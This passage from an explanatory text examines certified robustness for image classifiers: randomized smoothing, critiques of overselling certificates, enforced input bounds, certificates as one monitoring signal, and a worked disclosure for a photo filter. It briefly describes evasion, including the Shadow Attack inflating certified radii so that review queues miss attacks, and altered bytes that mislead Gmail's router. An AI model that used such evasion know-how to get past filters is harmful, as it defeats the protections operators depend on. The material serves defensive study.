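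The drawbacks of certification may also shrink. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Leino that, when classes lie far enough apart, some function classifies perfectly and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to the exact distance to its decision boundary. Nobody knows how to train a network to be that function, and Leino notes that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would need.

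### The charge of security theatre

Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates rule out whole families of attacks. Their 2025 charge of "security theater" is that words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection, which may lead a company to decide that it needs no other security measures. Attackers can then exploit whatever the proof doesn't cover.

Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They agree, but expect the false sense of security to draw attention away from other defences and from improving the model. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for technical users, who can be expected to read the conditions. They reply that certificates will spread to people who do not understand the conditions, so researchers should explain those conditions now.

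Both replies are predictions about behaviour, and Cullen and colleagues cite no study of people who relied too heavily on a certificate. With so few certified systems in use, there may be little to study. Their nearest evidence is an analogy with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Critics of differential privacy have warned that companies could advertise a privacy guarantee while giving users little real protection. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports describing certificates more accurately rather than abandoning them, which is much the same as what Cullen and colleagues ask for.

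### Making the bound true

A defender can sometimes design the system to limit the attacker instead of assuming a limit. Suppose a factory monitor reads 40 sensors, each scaled from 0 to 1, and an intruder can reach the wiring of three of them. The monitor rejects any reading outside the sensor's normal operating range, which is 0.2 wide. The original and altered readings both lie in that range, so the intruder can change each of the three by at most 0.2, and the whole change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35. A certificate with that radius covers everything the intruder can do without triggering the range check. This coverage still depends on assumptions about the wiring, which engineers can inspect.

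The same calculation gives nothing useful for an uploaded photograph. A format check can require a 224 by 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, but the uploader controls all 150,528 values, so the largest possible change is √150,528, or about 388. Checking format and size is still worthwhile, because it fixes exactly what the model receives and stops attacks on the software that decodes the file. Removing parts of a file that don't affect how it works, such as comments in a PDF, would also remove some of the bytes that Nasr and colleagues altered to mislead Gmail's router.

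A defender who controls the sensor can go further. If a company owns the camera and the camera signs each picture cryptographically, nobody can alter pixels on the way to the model without invalidating the signature. This rules out the attack that ℓ2 certificates were designed for, so the company no longer needs a certificate against it. People can still change the scene in front of the camera by wearing patterned clothes or putting stickers on signs. A defender who holds the original doesn't need a certificate either, because they can classify the original. Enforced bounds are therefore most useful in cases like the factory, where the model needs readings that an intruder can partly control.

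It is often easier to limit how many items an attacker can alter than how much the attacker can alter each one. An operator can restrict a retrieval system to vetted publishers and accept one passage from each, so an attacker must compromise three publishers to plant three passages. Developers can stop the purchased-domain attack on training data by checking image fingerprints.

A defender has no such control when outsiders write the whole input, as with malware, phishing pages, jailbreak prompts and most uploads. A service that accepts files from strangers cannot check how the strangers made them.

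### Using certificates as one signal among several

Cullen and colleagues advise defenders who can only guess the bound to act when an input lacks a certificate, but many ordinary inputs lack one too. In the ResNet results, about 30 per cent of unaltered images fail certification at a radius of 0.14. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks that stay within the budget and change the answer, all 10 will be among roughly 3,000 failures. A failed input is about three times as likely to be an attack as an average input, but the chance is still only 1 in 300, so blocking every failure would mostly block ordinary users. It makes more sense to send failures to a further check. That check should use different evidence, such as account history, because passing failures to a second certified model can undo the guarantee.

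The failures are more informative as a group than individually. If 30 per cent of 10,000 daily inputs normally fail, chance alone typically moves the count by about 46 either way. A rise of 140 would be unusual and could reveal an attack campaign even if no single input looked suspicious. Ordinary traffic also changes from day to day, so an operator would have to learn the normal variation first.

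Defenders can also rank inputs by certified radius and have reviewers start with the smallest. The ResNet and transformer results from Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest that this works well for ordinary mistakes. The next table groups their images by radius, assuming they used the same noise level throughout.

| Certified radius | ResNet: wrong answers | Transformer: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
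| 0.25 to 0.50 | 41% | 66% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 29% | 60% |
| Above 0.75 | 10% | 19% |

A reviewer who checked only the images in the top row would find many errors with little work. But the ranking is a heuristic, and an attacker who knows about it can exploit it. On CIFAR-10, the Shadow Attack gave altered images larger average radii than unaltered ones, so reviewers who started with the smallest radius would reach most of the attacks last.

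Running a full certificate on every input takes a lot of computation, but defenders can reduce it. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried their single-run check first and ran ordinary smoothing only on the images it rejected. This took an average of 829 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and the share of images approved rose from 70 to 72 per cent. The guarantee is then an average one, as with the single-run check alone. Defenders can also use separate certificates for separate attacks. The patch defence of Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each, so a service with modest traffic could run it beside an ℓ2 certificate. Zhou and colleagues warn against defences that lower ordinary accuracy, because attackers can then start from more unaltered images that the model already mislabels.

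Cullen and colleagues want organisations to fit such signals into their existing risk management. They point to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, both of which treat security as continuous monitoring rather than a single test. Under such a scheme, a certificate is one record among several. A small organisation might only log the radius with each decision for its auditors, while a larger one might pass it on to later checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's report on attacks, gives organisations a common vocabulary for this work. According to the OECD's summary, it pairs each type of attack with possible defences and their limitations. A defender could mark which of these attacks the certificate covers, though most would need some other control.

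### Learning without a stated threat model

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, tried to remove the need to guess what an attacker may change. Their learner is given no description of the possible changes and learns instead from a program that finds attacks, which may be perfect or imperfect, or from a live attacker whose successes are discovered afterwards.

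A guarantee is possible without a norm or a budget. As a simple case, suppose the defender has a list of N candidate classifiers, one of which gives the right answer on every input the attacker could produce.

1. The defender answers each input by a majority vote of the candidates still on the list.
2. When an attack succeeds, the defender learns the correct label and deletes every candidate that got the input wrong. The majority was wrong, so at least half of the list goes.
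3. The perfect candidate always stays, so the list can halve at most log₂N times, and no more than log₂N attacks ever succeed.

With about a million candidates, the limit is 20 successful attacks. For infinite lists, Montasser and colleagues replace log₂N with the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. They prove that learning from a perfect attack program is possible exactly when this number is finite. The dimension is infinite even for the rule "answer yes if x exceeds a cut-off" when x can be any real number, since an opponent can always choose a new x between the earlier ones nearest the cut-off on either side.

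The guarantee is far from practical for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so the simple argument only limits successful attacks to 32 million, and nobody could compute a vote among that many candidate networks. Montasser and colleagues call their own methods "perhaps not easily implementable". The defender must also find out about each successful attack, and at least one candidate must correctly classify everything the attacker might try. The assumption that such a candidate exists may be no easier to verify than a budget.

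A classifier that can abstain allows a different guarantee. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, includes Rejectron, a method that trains a classifier on labelled data and then examines a batch of unlabelled inputs received in deployment. It searches for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on the batch, and rejects the inputs where they disagree. The batch can contain any inputs. With suitable settings, the share of ordinary inputs rejected and the share of errors are both of order √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the classifiers. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, that is roughly 10 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method may reject most of the attacker's inputs, which is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a car reading a road sign.

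Most practical work trains networks to cope with attacks not used in training, and its results are measured rather than proved. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks and tested it on others. They then repeated the training with a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores.

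| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| ℓ2, size 0.5 (used in training) | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Slight warping | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| ℓ∞, 8 steps | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Recolouring | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Worst of the four attacks for each picture | 1.2% | 31.3% |

The penalty comes from a theorem that limits the gap between a network's errors under two attacks by how far each attack can move the network's scores. A defender can measure that movement only for known attacks, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a limit for an unknown one. In a separate test on 12 types of attack, no network trained on a single type, with or without a penalty, classified more than 8.4 per cent of pictures correctly under the worst attack for each picture.

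Dai and colleagues therefore plan for repairs. They define success by a strict error limit for known attacks, a looser one for new attacks, and a deadline for getting from the looser limit to the strict one. When the warping attack appeared, retraining on it alone took 2.8 hours but cut accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent. With the penalty, retraining took 4.2 hours and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell only from 69.8 to 62.2 per cent. This approach keeps the cycle of attack and repair that certificates were supposed to end, but it makes repairs faster and handles warping and recolouring, which an ℓ2 certificate does not.

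An unknown budget causes trouble even when the defender knows the norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes. A network trained on changes of 1 step classified 86.8 per cent of pictures correctly against attacks of that size, but only 20.5 per cent against changes of 8 steps. Training on 8 steps raised accuracy against 8-step attacks to 43.1 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.1 to 84.1 per cent. Hou and Liu's own network takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals to suit. This let it reach 93.9 per cent on unaltered pictures and 45.2 per cent at 8 steps. The defender still has to supply the budget, although Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a wrong value. The results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset,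 where a larger version of their network scored 21.8 per cent at 8 steps, compared with 39.6 per cent for a network trained only for that size.

Cleaning the input with a generative model is less tied to one norm. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports results for two such defences tuned on ℓ∞ attacks. They classified 44 and 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under ℓ1 attacks, and 61 and 63 per cent under ℓ2 attacks. DiffPure, which had no such tuning, scored 44 per cent under ℓ1 and 61 per cent under ℓ2, so the tuning added little protection against other norms.

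### A worked statement for an image filter

Suppose a marketplace advertises its photograph filter with the words "Certified robust: attackers cannot fool it." The filter uses randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. It approves or blocks a photograph only if the certified radius is at least 0.5, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. In this invented example, the company tests the filter on 10,000 labelled photographs and gets the following results.

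| Photographs | Filter approves | Filter blocks | Reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 allowed | 7,600 | 190 | 1,710 |
| 500 banned | 40 | 300 | 160 |

If the filter had to answer without a certificate, it would approve 60 of the last 160 and block 100, so it classes 400 of the 500 banned photographs as banned. An uploader who changes one of those 400 by at most 0.5 cannot get it approved, because approval needs a certificate, and by Theorem 5.4 a certified answer of "allowed" would mean that the filter also classed the original as allowed. At most, the uploader can get the photograph sent to a reviewer. The other 100 are at risk, including the 60 that now go to reviewers, because a small change might get them certified as allowed.

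So attackers within the budget can get at most 20 per cent of the banned test photographs approved. Because there are only 500 of these photographs, the margin at 99.9 per cent confidence is again about 9 points, which raises the limit to about 29 per cent. The company could replace its slogan with this statement.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Norm and radius | Changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1, after the filter resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 |
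| Size of change allowed | One value by 127 brightness steps, or every value by a third of a step |
| Share of inputs covered | The filter certifies 81 per cent of ordinary photographs, and reviewers handle the other 19 per cent |
| Guarantee | Changes within the radius can get at most 29 per cent of banned photographs approved, if they resemble those in the test |
| Errors without an attack | The filter approves about 8 per cent of unaltered banned photographs, and possibly as many as 17 per cent |
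| Sampling error | Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being false |
| Software assumptions | The company trained the model itself, certifies the version it runs, draws fresh noise for each photograph by the integer method and tests its random number generator |
| Attacks not covered | Larger changes, cropping, rotation, recolouring, stickers, generated images, poisoned training data, uploaders who try many banned photographs until one passes, and uploads made to overload the reviewers |

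A change of one brightness step in every pixel value has an ℓ2 size of 1.5, three times the certified radius. Unlike the slogan, this comparison gives a buyer a basis for keeping the reviewers, asking for a test with more banned photographs, or deciding that the certificate isn't worth the computing time.
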